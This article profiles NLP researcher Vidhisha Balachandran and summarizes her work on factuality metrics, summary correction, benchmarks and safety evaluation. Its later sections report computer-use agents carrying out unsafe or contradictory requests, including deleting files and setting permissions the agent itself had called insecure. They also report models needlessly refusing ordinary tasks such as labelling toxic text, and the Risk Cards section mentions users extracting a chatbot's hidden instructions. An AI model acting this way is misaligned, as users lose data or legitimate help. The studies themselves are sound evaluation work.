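# Vidhisha Balachandran: from doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon to Microsoft Research AI Frontiers

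## Education, internships and the move to Microsoft Research

Vidhisha Balachandran is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the part of computing that deals with human language. She completed a PhD at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 and then joined AI Frontiers, a lab within Microsoft Research. Most of her work concerns language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a passage. They write by making that prediction repeatedly.

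A language model's output is not guaranteed to be true. The model can produce a fluent sentence with or without evidence for it, and a reader cannot tell which from the prose. This problem of reliability connects papers by Balachandran that otherwise have little in common. A model is reliable to the degree that evidence supports its output, its answers stay consistent from one attempt to the next, and it does what the user asked. On her Microsoft Research staff profile, Balachandran describes her focus as "evaluating and improving reliability concerns in language systems". This evaluation usually involves a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

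### Bangalore and Pittsburgh

Balachandran received her first degree, in computer science and engineering, from PES Institute of Technology in Bangalore in 2015. She then worked for two years at Flipkart, the Indian online retailer, before going to Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh. William Cohen advised her master's degree, which she finished in 2019. The earliest paper in Balachandran's own list, *Publications*, is a 2018 workshop paper on generating definitions for software terms, which she wrote with Cohen and two others.

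She stayed at the institute for her doctorate. Yulia Tsvetkov was her adviser, and the late Jaime Carbonell also advised her in the early years. Both co-authored *StructSum*, a 2021 paper on summarization, with her. She proposed her thesis in April 2023 and completed it the following year under the title *Designing Transparent and Factual Text Generation Systems Grounded in Language Structure* (Balachandran, 2024).

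In 2023 Balachandran also spoke to audiences outside her field. In May she gave a talk on correcting factual errors to a research group in SemaFor, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on detecting falsified media. In June she spoke about the harms of language models at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies technology policy. In August the EECS Rising Stars programme selected her for its annual workshop for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science who are considering academic careers.

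### Three summers as an intern

Balachandran spent the summer of 2019 with Google's Language team, where Cohen and Michael Collins were her hosts. Both co-authored *Investigating the Effect of Background Knowledge on Natural Questions* (Balachandran, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) with her, which suggests that the paper is connected to the internship, although it appeared two years later.

The paper is about two sources a question-answering system can use, ordinary text and a knowledge base, which stores facts as links between entities. For example, one link might join a novel to its author, and another might join the author to a birthplace. Earlier researchers had shown that a system does better with both sources, but only for questions that the knowledge base could answer by itself. Natural Questions, a Google dataset of real search queries, contains many questions that a knowledge base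 alone cannot answer.

Balachandran and colleagues therefore selected a subset of the dataset, which they named Factual Questions. For each question in it, the knowledge base has a path of links from an entity in the question to an entity in the answer, but the system must still take its answer from text. They then added these paths to the input of text-based systems, using a simple method that does not depend on the model.

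They tested this with two kinds of retriever, the component that chooses which facts to pass on. The first was an oracle with access to the right paths, which set a high upper bound on what the method could achieve. The second kind had to find the facts unaided, using variants of Personalized PageRank. This algorithm starts a random walk at the entities in the question, follows links through the knowledge base, and ranks other entities by how often the walk reaches them. These retrievers often missed the answer entity, and the systems that relied on them answered no better than before.

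The oracle makes this negative result useful because the problem can be traced to the search for facts, and the paper concludes that retrieval is the bottleneck. Without the oracle, one might have concluded that facts from a knowledge base do not help with real questions. However, the upper bound applies only to questions that have a path to their answer in the knowledge base, because the subset was constructed to include only those.

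Balachandran spent the next summer, in 2020, at Google Brain, working on retrieval itself. Her hosts, Niki Parmar and Ashish Vaswani, had both helped to invent the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. She co-wrote the resulting paper, *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (2021), with Parmar, Vaswani and Tsvetkov.

REALM, a model that Google researchers published in 2020, looks up documents before it answers. It uses dense retrieval, which represents the question and each candidate passage as a vector, a long list of numbers, and selects the passages whose vectors best match the question's. Older methods such as BM25 match the words themselves, so they can miss a relevant passage that uses different vocabulary. REALM first learns to fill in hidden words using documents it has looked up, then trains on questions and their answers.

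By 2021 newer systems were beating REALM. Balachandran and colleagues argued that part of the gap arose because REALM's developers had trained it with fewer resources. They also criticized the noisy signal that the retriever learned from in the second stage. (Such noise can arise when training rewards any passage that contains the answer's words, even if it mentions them by accident.) Their version, REALM++, kept the same architecture and changed only the training and inference setups, including a better signal for the retriever. It was about 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the original, took less time to train, and matched models with three times as many parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns).

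This gain is useful in practice, and it also shows that published scores alone can mislead when comparing models. A good part of REALM's deficit came from its training, but anyone who saw only those scores would have attributed it to the model's design.

Balachandran spent the summer of 2021 on her third internship, at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, with Matthew Peters and Pradeep Dasigi. Neither co-authored any paper on her list, which runs to 2023. Dasigi and Balachandran are both co-authors of *The Art of Saying No*, a 2024 paper about when models should decline requests, but nothing connects that paper with the internship.

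### AI Frontiers

Balachandran's exact starting date at Microsoft is not public. She was still a doctoral student in January 2024, and Microsoft published its first report with her name on it that September, so she probably joined between those dates. Her personal website still describes her as a PhD candidate and lists no papers after 2023.

The lab was itself new, founded in October 2023 according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2024), and its director was Ece Kamar. John Langford, a machine learning researcher who helped set it up, recalls in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that the release of ChatGPT convinced several people at Microsoft Research that their usual way of working was no longer adequate. A single researcher with a clever idea could not move fast enough, or assemble strong enough baselines (existing methods used to test a new one) to persuade anybody that the idea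 was worth pursuing. The new lab was meant to organize people into coherent joint efforts. It had about 50 members and was often short of computing power.

Rafah Hosn, who managed the lab's programmes, described its research as three layers in a podcast interview, Hosn and Huizinga's *Ideas*. The bottom layer was new designs and training data for large general-purpose models. The middle layer was fine-tuning, the further training that specializes a model, often a small one. The top layer was agents, systems that coordinate one or more models to carry out complex tasks and, the lab hoped, to learn on the job. Rigorous evaluation and safety were meant to be part of all three. Balachandran's Microsoft papers are mostly in this evaluation and safety work, although she also co-wrote the technical report on Phi-4-reasoning, one of the lab's own models.

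She was a Senior Researcher there by April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) published a short biography, *Vidhisha Balachandran* (2025). Her Microsoft Research profile still listed her under that title in January 2026. The lab's team list, which Microsoft Research last changed on 10 July 2026, does not include her, and neither does the short list of alumni beneath it. Staff pages are often incomplete, so her absence is weak evidence that she had left.

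In September 2026 the lab moved from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the company's larger AI division. Microsoft Research announced the move in a 14 September update to its *AI Frontiers* page, which described the division as "a natural fit". Langford disagrees, saying that the leaders of Microsoft AI, who came from the start-up Inflection, believe in scaling models up and are "aggressively not research" in outlook, though he concedes that returns to scale are easier for a business to predict. This is one participant's account, and he has a stake in the matter. Neither he nor the lab says what Balachandran's role is after the move, and it remains unconfirmed as of December 2026.

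### Colleagues and author order

A lab that does research in groups produces papers with many authors, which makes it harder to tell who did what. CSAuthors, an online bibliography, lists at least 47 papers by Balachandran between 2018 and 2025. That count is too high, because the site includes her thesis and often counts a preprint and its published version separately. The number is still large, and she clearly did not play the same part in every paper.

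At Microsoft she has worked repeatedly with the same few people. Microsoft Research's list of her publications includes eight papers, dated September 2024 to October 2025, that she wrote with colleagues from the company. Besmira Nushi co-wrote seven of them, Safoora Yousefi six, Vibhav Vineet five and Neel Joshi four. Eric Horvitz, named as Chief Scientific Officer in Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group* listing, co-wrote two, both about a model's internal activity as it generates text. Nushi has since moved to the chip maker NVIDIA.

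In this field, the first name on a paper usually belongs to the person who did most of the work, and the last to a supervisor. Balachandran's doctoral papers fit this convention, and she is listed first on both of the Google papers, for instance. A 2023 survey of the harms that language models cause has asterisks beside her name and Sachin Kumar's, which by custom means the two contributed equally.

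The convention of listing the main contributor first does not apply to the two large evaluation reports from Microsoft. *Eureka*, from September 2024, compares the abilities of large models, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, from March 2025, examines what models gain from extra computation when they answer. Balachandran's name comes first on both, and later papers cite the second as "Balachandran et al.". But Microsoft Research lists the names alphabetically, from Balachandran to Yousefi, with one slip in the second report, where Lara comes before Langford. She may have led one or both reports, but the order of names is no evidence that she did. The Phi-4-reasoning report is also alphabetical, and she comes fourth among more than twenty people, after Abdin, Agarwal and Awadallah.

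*Tracing the Traces* (Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a leading role. It tries to predict from a model's internal states whether its reasoning will end in a correct answer. The first author, Martina Vilas of Goethe University Frankfurt, did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research. Balachandran is the last of the five authors, and she and Vilas are the corresponding authors. Here the order is not alphabetical, and Horvitz, by far the most senior of the group, is fourth, so Balachandran was presumably put last for a reason. Her own hosts were also listed last on the papers from her Google internships, Cohen on the first and Parmar on the second.

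## Doctoral-period research on factual errors and harm in generated text

Balachandran's doctoral work deals mainly with factual errors. A factual error is a statement in generated text that its source contradicts or does not support or, where the model had no source to work from, a statement that is false. An invented news item shows why the definition needs both parts:

Lisbon's city council voted on Tuesday to close a public swimming pool in June. Engineers had found cracks in the roof. The pool opened in 1974.

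Suppose a model summarizes this as "Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, will close a pool in July that opened in 1974." "July" is an error because it contradicts the article. Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but that fact isn't in the article, so anyone who checks the summary against the article alone has to count it as an error too. If the reporter wrote 1974 by mistake and the pool opened in 1964, the summary is faithful to the article but still misinforms the reader, and only outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

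In Balachandran's papers on summarization, a statement counts as correct if the source article supports it. Her later papers on chatbots use evidence from the web or Wikipedia instead, so the same sentence can count as correct in one paper and as an error in another.

In her thesis, she argues that the structure of language can make text generation more transparent and more factual. This structure includes who did what to whom within a sentence and how one sentence follows from another. An early example is *StructSum* (2020), a summarizer that uses a representation of how a document's sentences relate to each other, as well as the words themselves. She and her colleagues published it at a conference in 2021. In her next paper, she used structure to classify errors.

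### FRANK

By 2021 researchers had proposed several automatic metrics for factual errors in generated summaries, but they had no common test for comparing the metrics. Each metric also rated a summary only as a whole, without identifying the kinds of error it contained. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) addressed both problems. It sorted errors into seven categories by the linguistic level at which they arise.

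| Where the error arises | Category | Example, using the Lisbon item |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Predicate | The council refused to close the pool. |
| | Entity | Porto's city council voted to close the pool. |
| | Circumstance | The pool will close in July. |
| Between statements | Coreference | Engineers found cracks in the roof. They voted to close the pool. |
| | Discourse link | The council voted to close the pool, and engineers then found cracks. |
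| In checking against the article | Out of article | Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. |
| | Grammatical | The pool council have cracks closing. |

They applied these categories to 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles from two standard datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. CNN/DailyMail summaries are about three sentences long and stay close to the article's wording. XSum summaries, which are of BBC articles, are a single sentence and rephrase much more. Five systems each summarized 250 CNN/DailyMail articles, and four each summarized 250 XSum articles. The systems ranged from older recurrent networks to BART, a transformer trained first on a large body of general text and then on summaries.

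The annotators were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had to pass a qualifying test. Three of them read each summary, marked each sentence as factual or not, and chose a category for any error. They agreed moderately well on whether a sentence was factual, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on the category of error, at 0.39, even when all three thought the sentence was wrong. Their majority verdicts closely matched an expert's, at 0.86, though the expert's sample came from only 20 summaries.

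The annotators found errors in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, BART made errors in 27% of its summaries and the pointer-generator network, an older system, in 26%, probably because the older system can copy words directly from the article. The *StructSum* experiments had already shown that it often copied whole sentences. On XSum, where a good summary has to rephrase, more than 96% of the pointer-generator network's summaries contained errors. A system can therefore have a low error rate because it copies text and hardly summarizes at all. These systems are out of date, but the same problem affects any score that measures only accuracy.

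Pagnoni and colleagues then compared the automatic metrics with the annotators' judgments. A metric can seem to agree with people merely because it gives low scores to everything from XSum, so they used partial correlations, which remove the effects of the dataset and the summarization system. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. BERTScore, which compares the words of the summary and the article in context, had the highest overall correlation, at 0.27. FactCC, a classifier trained on artificially corrupted summaries, reached 0.20, although it came first when they compared rankings instead of raw scores. ROUGE, which only counts overlaps with a human-written summary, reached 0.14. FEQA, which turns the summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers, scored 0.00.

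The categories help explain why. FactCC was the best metric for errors within a statement, but its scores were almost unrelated to errors between statements. Its developers had trained it on simple mistakes, such as swapped pronouns, but real systems make more complicated ones.

### Training a model to repair summaries

Attempts to correct errors had the same weakness. Researchers had trained correction models on summaries in which they had used rules to insert errors, such as swapping one date for another. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) used a language model to generate the errors instead, and called the resulting system FactEdit.

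Balachandran and colleagues took sentences from news articles, hid the subject, the object or the relation between them, and trained a model to restore the missing phrase from the rest of the article. They then gave the model human-written summaries with similar blanks. For "The pool will close in ___", such a model might rank "June" first and "July" or "the spring" lower. They used the answers ranked fifth to fifteenth, which tend to be fluent and plausible but wrong. In a manual check of 500 examples, more than 90% were wrong.

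This gave them a large set of incorrect summaries, each paired with the correct original, and they trained a second model to recover the original from the incorrect version. For each sentence, this model receives the whole summary and the most relevant passages of the article. A fifth of the training examples had summaries that were already correct, to teach the model to leave correct text unchanged. The model needs only a summary and its article, so it can be applied to the output of any summarization system.

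They tested it on the summaries in FRANK, using the automatic metrics FactCC and Ent-DAE (a classifier that uses grammatical structure). By Ent-DAE, the share of factual summaries rose by about 11 percentage points on CNN/DailyMail and about 31 on XSum, averaged across systems. By FactCC, the gains were smaller, at about 5 and 24 points.

The 11-point average leaves out the pointer-generator network, whose scores fell after correction; including it lowers the average to about 8. The gains were also largest for weak systems. When Balachandran and colleagues corrected summaries that BART, a good summarizer, had written for the full test sets, neither metric rose by more than two points on either dataset. The older, rule-based approach did far worse on these summaries, cutting the FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail from 76 to 50, so the new training data was clearly better.

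Another difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that the metrics agree only weakly with human judgments. FRANK had shown this for FactCC and an earlier version of DAE. In a small human check, two annotators rated 20 summaries for factuality on a five-point scale, giving the new method 3.3 and the rule-based one 3.1. This supports the claim of an improvement but doesn't show that it was as large as 31 points suggests. The corrector can also rewrite summaries that were already correct, or add new errors.

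### Better detectors, and a different standard of truth

Feng, Balachandran and colleagues (2023) built *FactKB* to improve on weak metrics, starting from FRANK's finding that many errors concern entities and the relations between them. They turned facts from a knowledge base into sentences, hid parts of them, and trained a language model to fill the gaps. In one version, each training example strings together facts from a random walk of five links through the knowledge base. They then trained the model further on summaries that people had labelled as factual or not.

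That version reached a correlation of 0.47 with the judgments of FRANK's annotators, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier metric. It also outperformed other metrics when Feng and colleagues tested it on scientific claims instead of news, though its accuracy there was only about 60 to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. FactKB returns a single verdict on the whole summary and cannot show where the error is, so it lacks some of the detail that FRANK had introduced.

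In *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) restored that detail and studied chatbots answering questions, where there is no article to check against. They instead count a statement as a hallucination if evidence from the web contradicts it or cannot confirm it. By this standard, a chatbot can say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but it makes an error if it repeats the newspaper's wrong date for the pool.

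They defined six types of error. Three involve contradiction: a wrong entity, a wrong relation, or a sentence that is wrong as a whole. The other three are invented things, subjective claims, and unverifiable statements. Twenty students marked these errors in about 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. Between 60 and 70% of each model's answers contained at least one error.

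The paper's editing model, FAVA, looks up five Wikipedia passages, marks the errors in an answer, labels their type and suggests corrections. Mishra and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 passages into which ChatGPT and GPT-4 had inserted mistakes, an approach they credit to Balachandran's 2022 paper, among others. At finding errors in ChatGPT's answers and naming their type, FAVA had an F1 score of 48.1 out of 100, against 34.2 for GPT-4. (F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that are found.) GPT-4 worked without the Wikipedia passages because including them would have cost too much, so part of FAVA's lead may come from the passages rather than its training. ChatGPT had the same kind of access in one comparison and scored 24.4.

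FAVA was weakest on invented and unverifiable statements, which is unsurprising because five passages are rarely enough to establish that something does not exist. These comparisons are now out of date. In *FRED* (2025), a fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small Phi-4 model came first on FAVA's data. OpenAI's o3 came second without fine-tuning, with an F1 of 89.7 on the simpler task of deciding whether there was any error.

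### What the metrics measure

All this work depends on the metrics responding to facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested whether six of them do in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* They added empty text to summaries, such as the phrase "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. These additions don't alter any facts, so the scores should not have changed.

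Scores on four of the six metrics rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when a person had corrected the errors. In one example that Ramprasad and Wallace chose for its large increase, the score for a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 on the AlignScore metric. The phrases received substantial scores even with no summary attached.

The most robust metric, which was also the simplest, asks a general language model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate the summary against its source. The empty phrases hardly affected its scores, but it sometimes made errors with true statements that the source does not contain. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave the model articles altered to contradict well-known facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a faithful one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the article was accurate. The rate is low, but this error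 suggests that the model sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the article.

Ramprasad and Wallace did not test FactCC, Ent-DAE or FactKB, so their result does not directly refute the findings above. But like several of the metrics that failed, these are classifiers trained to score a summary against a document, and there is little reason to assume that they avoid the same problem. The risk is greatest for the 2022 correction method, because a corrector changes the wording of a summary as well as its facts. The method made large gains on automatic metrics and small gains with human raters, as one would expect if some of the improvement were superficial, but 20 summaries are too few to settle the question.

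### Showing the evidence

*FACTS&EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that shows readers the basis for a score, since a single score can mislead on its own. The tool continues Balachandran's doctoral research, although she was at Microsoft by then. Her co-authors, including Tsvetkov, were at the University of Washington.

A user pastes in text, and a language model splits it into small claims. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone. For example, "headaches are a common side effect of this treatment" must name the treatment to be useful as a web search. The tool searches the web for each claim and picks out the relevant passages. The model then assesses whether each passage supports the claim and generates an explanation.

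The tool shows the user each sentence in red, orange or green, according to the share of the evidence that supports it, with the claims, the passages and the model's reasoning beneath. It also labels each passage by type of source, such as news, blog or scientific article. Someone checking medical advice can exclude blogs and social media, and the tool recalculates the score. For the Lisbon pool, a reader might find that one newspaper gives 1974 and a city website gives 1964, and could decide which to believe.

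The score is crude because it gives every passage equal weight, so three blogs that copied the same mistake would outweigh one official record unless the user intervened. But the user can at least see that this has happened, which wouldn't be possible with a verdict alone.

Boonsanong and colleagues tested the tool on FAVA's benchmark, where it beat their baselines by about 44 F1 points on average. That margin overstates the improvement over earlier systems because the baselines did not include FAVA, only ChatGPT and GPT-4 checking text by themselves or with a fixed set of Wikipedia documents. FAVA had scored about 80 at deciding whether a sentence contains an error, while the new tool scored 84 on ChatGPT's text and 87 on Llama 2's, so the gain over the best earlier system was probably closer to five points. The experiments measured only the tool's verdicts, not whether people who use it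 become better at judging what to trust.

Finding the right evidence remained the main difficulty. In a sample of 30 wrong verdicts, 53% came from failing to retrieve useful passages, 27% from badly formed claims and 20% from the judgement itself. Replacing the best retriever with BM25, an older word-matching method, cut the score on ChatGPT's text from 84 to 46. Balachandran and her co-authors had reached much the same conclusion about question answering in their 2021 paper on Natural Questions.

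### From errors to harm

A false statement may do serious harm when a chatbot gives it to a voter asking about an election, but none in a short story. Balachandran's June 2023 talk at Georgetown, *Actionable Directions for Reporting and Mitigating Language Model Harms*, covered this and other kinds of harm. She argued that researchers had already listed many risks and now needed practical ways to deal with them. She presented two papers.

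*Language Generation Models Can Cause Harm*, the 2023 survey that Balachandran led with Sachin Kumar, sorts remedies by the stage at which they act. She and her co-authors also taught a tutorial that year, *Mitigating Societal Harms in Large Language Models*, which followed a similar order, from collecting data through developing the model to generating text. A developer might remove abusive material from the training data, change how the model learns, or filter what it writes. Balachandran's own correctors act at the end, once the text exists. The survey recommends moving from listing risks to acting on them, and Balachandran described it as a practical guide to the uses and limitations of each remedy.

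The other paper is about working out what could go wrong in a particular use, before any remedy is chosen. In *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that existing tools did not fit this task. They say general lists of harms are too broad to guide the assessment of one product, and documents about a single model are too narrow because many models share the same risks. Balachandran was the third of seven authors.

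A Risk Card names one risk, places it in existing classifications, and describes who could be harmed and how. It also gives the conditions required for the harm and a sample prompt with a harmful output. One card covers users who trick a chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. The developer could lose money or reputation, but only if an outsider obtains the real instructions, recognizes them and uses them. Derczynski and colleagues published a starter set of cards and invited others to add to it.

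They recommend that assessors first define exactly how people will use the model, then select the cards that apply and probe the model by hand for each one, recording both failed and successful attempts. The assessors should be independent of the company that supplies the model. When the risk is a stereotype, they should include members of the stereotyped group, who are best placed to recognize it.

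The insistence on manual work is the most contestable part. Derczynski and colleagues object that automated tests miss some harmful text, work poorly outside a few major languages, and become outdated as language changes, yet still produce scores that look reliable. The history of factuality metrics partly supports this view. But manual assessment is expensive and exposes assessors to a lot of disturbing text. Derczynski and colleagues concede both points and hope that sharing cards will spread the work. They also warn that companies could treat the cards as a formality, since recording a risk does not in itself reduce it.

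## Evaluating abilities, refusals and unsafe actions

A benchmark usually gives a model one score, which can mix three questions: whether the model can do a task, whether it should, and whether it notices partway through that it ought to stop. Suppose someone asks an assistant to email meeting notes to a client. The assistant might fail to find the file, find it but needlessly refuse to send it, or send it even though the last page contains private remarks about the client. A test that checks only whether the email was sent would give the first two outcomes a zero and count the third as a success.

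Balachandran has co-written papers on each of these questions.

### Eureka

*Eureka* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the broadest of the papers, compared the abilities of 12 leading models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1.

They thought that the tests companies usually cited when releasing a model had become too easy. Several models scored above 85% on well-known benchmarks, so a new release might improve on the last by only one or two points. Some high scores might also come from memorizing test questions. Leaderboards also averaged scores over many kinds of task, which hides where a model fails.

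Balachandran and colleagues therefore kept a benchmark only if it was still hard. As a rule of thumb, at least about half of the models had to score below 80%, either overall or under some important condition. Eight benchmarks met this standard, four with images and four with text alone. They then broke down the results by question content and test conditions. In one benchmark, Kitab, models must give information that meets several requirements, such as an author's books from a given decade. They separated these results by the number of requirements and by whether the model had reference text or had to rely on what it had learned in training.

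No model was best at every task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at ordering objects in an image by depth, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at ordering them by height. GPT-4o was best at detecting objects, and it was the only model that consistently did better when given both an image and a text description. Every model reasoned less well over longer texts. Factual error, the subject of Balachandran's doctorate, was still a large problem. On Kitab, less than 55% of what the models retrieved met the requirements, and they found less than a quarter of the correct answers.

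In a blog post about *Eureka*, the Microsoft team compares the models to triathletes with limited time to train. Two athletes can finish in the same time even if one swims better and the other runs better. The comparison fits the results, but it also implies that developers concentrate on some abilities to climb the rankings, and test scores alone cannot establish why the models differ.

The report also covers consistency, which most leaderboards leave out. Balachandran and colleagues gave each model identical prompts three times at temperature zero, which should minimize randomness. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results still differed between runs on 26% of a sample from MMMU, a set of questions with images, and on 14% of a sample from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. Two of the Llama models and Mistral Large were almost perfectly consistent.

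Scores moved much less than individual answers, by 1 to 4% within a subcategory, presumably because many of the changes cancelled out. The problem would barely show on a leaderboard, but a user who needs one particular answer could easily run into it. Even these shifts are as large as some of the improvements that companies report, although scores vary more on a small subcategory than on a whole benchmark.

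Updates cause a similar problem. If the old version of a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly and the new version answers 75, the new one may have gained 15 correct answers and lost 10. A product that depends on those 10 would get worse with the update. Balachandran and colleagues found several cases in the GPT, Claude and Llama families where more than 10% of results got worse after an update.

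Because the team kept only tests that were hard for models, the results show where the models differed, not how capable they were in general. Newer models have since replaced all 12, so the rankings are of historical interest. The method is less dated, and the team published its code and logs for others to reuse. Nushi, Balachandran and Joshi presented the work at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference.

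### Tests that language models write

Hard benchmarks do not stay hard for long, and writing new ones by hand is slow and expensive. In *BenchAgents*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) automated much of this work. Natasha Butt, the first author, did the research while at Microsoft. Butt and Balachandran, the last author, are the corresponding authors, which suggests that Balachandran supervised the project.

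The system divides the job among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The planning agent decides how the questions should vary and what conditions an answer must meet. The generation agent writes code to produce the questions. The verification agent checks that each question is clear, complete, consistent with the plan and possible to solve. The evaluation agent writes the code or instructions for marking the answers. A developer can correct the work at every stage.

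Butt and colleagues used it to make two benchmarks of 2,000 tasks each. In one, a model has to find a time for a meeting, given everyone's availability, the meeting's length and other conditions. A problem counts as harder when fewer of the available slots satisfy every condition. In the other, the model has to write a long text that includes, excludes or orders certain content. All seven models they tested did worse as the number of conditions grew.

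The calendar problems were mostly sound, with at least 93% passing each automatic check. Only 73% of the writing tasks passed the feasibility check, partly because the generation agent tended to include contradictory requirements. Butt and colleagues discarded every task that failed a check. But when two people reviewed 50 of the writing tasks, the verification agent's feasibility verdicts matched theirs only 76% of the time, so some impossible tasks probably survived.

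Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o served as all four agents, marked the writing tasks, and was one of the models under test. Anything it tends to miss could affect the questions, the checks and the marks at once.

Later work suggests that a purpose-built procedure does help. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, built software engineering benchmarks from written specifications at an average cost of $0.79 per task. They found that 180 of 198 tasks met all their criteria, compared with 10 of 200 from Codex, a general-purpose coding agent. They still conclude that someone has to check whether a task is valid, not just whether its code runs.

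### Requests that a model should decline

BenchAgents removes calendar problems that have no solution because they would be an unfair test of ability. But real users ask for meetings that can't be scheduled, and the right response is to tell them no slot exists.

*The Art of Saying No*, which Microsoft lists among the papers at NeurIPS 2024, is about contextual noncompliance, which means declining all or part of a request because of what it asks. The term covers harmful requests, as well as questions that nobody can answer and questions that assume something false. Faeze Brahman is the first of the paper's 14 authors and Balachandran is the third. Kumar and Tsvetkov are also authors.

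For example, a user might ask for a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago. The request is harmless, but YouTube dates from 2005, so no such video exists. A model that returns the oldest video it can find, without comment, follows the request as closely as possible but leaves the user with a false belief. A better answer would correct the mistake and then offer the old video.

A model can also refuse requests it should answer. If a test only checked whether a model refuses when it should, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so evaluations also need to check whether it helps when it should.

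Eureka contains a good example of needless refusal. In Toxigen, one of its benchmarks, models label statements about demographic groups as toxic or neutral, a task useful to website moderators. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude models often refused. Counting refusals as wrong answers would make these models seem unable to recognize toxic text, when in many cases they had given no answer. Balachandran and colleagues reported refusals separately and also tested whether the models produced toxic text. Only GPT-4o was both accurate at detecting toxic text and unlikely to produce it.

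### Agents that do not stop

A computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does none until a person acts on it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied what they call blind goal-directedness, the tendency of these agents to pursue the user's goal even when it is unsafe, infeasible or contradictory. Erfan Shayegani did the work as an intern at Microsoft, and Balachandran is one of the paper's nine authors. It appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

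They describe three patterns. In the first, the agent ignores context. If told to copy the text of a file into a comment on someone's social media post, it might do so even though the text is a death threat. In the second, it guesses at missing details. For example, a user asks it to run the script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts, so the agent picks one by its name and deletes every file. In the third, the goal contradicts itself or is impossible, as when a user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everybody permission to read and change them. The 46-year-old YouTube video is another example of the third pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to find it by sorting the site's videos by date and kept scrolling.

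Shayegani and colleagues wrote 30 tasks for each pattern and called the benchmark BLIND-ACT. The agents worked on a simulated desktop computer and could take up to 15 steps per task. A language model judged whether each agent had shown blind goal-directedness and, if so, whether it had completed the unwanted action. The last column below gives the results when an extra prompt told the agents to consider safety and feasibility and to reflect before each step.

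| Model | Showed the behaviour | Carried it through | Showed it despite the extra prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 58% | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 89% | 18% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 87% | 58% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 54% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 21% | 89% |
| Computer-Use-Preview (OpenAI) | 73% | 43% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 36% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 39% | 21% |
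| Average | 81% | 41% | 61% |

The two small models, Llama and Qwen, completed the fewest unsafe actions, but only because they were too weak to finish them. They went wrong about as often as GPT-4.1, and a more capable version with the same tendency would do more harm. Claude Opus 4 went wrong less often, but when it did, it completed the unsafe action about 61% of the time, close to GPT-4.1's 64%. Small gaps between agents mean little, since with 90 tasks the sampling error is roughly ten percentage points either way.

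The extra prompt helped most agents, and Claude Opus 4 most of all. An agent that improves so much after a few sentences of instruction must already have been able to recognize many of the problems. But every task in BLIND-ACT contains a trap, so an agent that refused all 90 would score perfectly. The results therefore don't measure whether the prompt also made agents refuse ordinary work.

Agents sometimes recognized a problem and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that the file permissions it was about to set were insecure, recommended safer ones, and then set the insecure ones. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a request to reserve 20,000 gigabytes on a 54-gigabyte disk was unsafe and unrealistic, but proceeded because the user had asked for it. Shayegani and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not count how often they happened. Even a few such cases matter for safety because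 they show that an agent can write sensible reasoning and still act unsafely.

### How far to trust the rates

The judge was o4-mini, also one of the nine agents tested. Its input was each agent's reasoning and actions, plus a note on what to look for in that task. To check the judge, three authors labelled 48 GPT-4.1 runs and took the majority verdict. Its verdicts on blind goal-directedness matched theirs in 45 of the 48 runs (93.75%).

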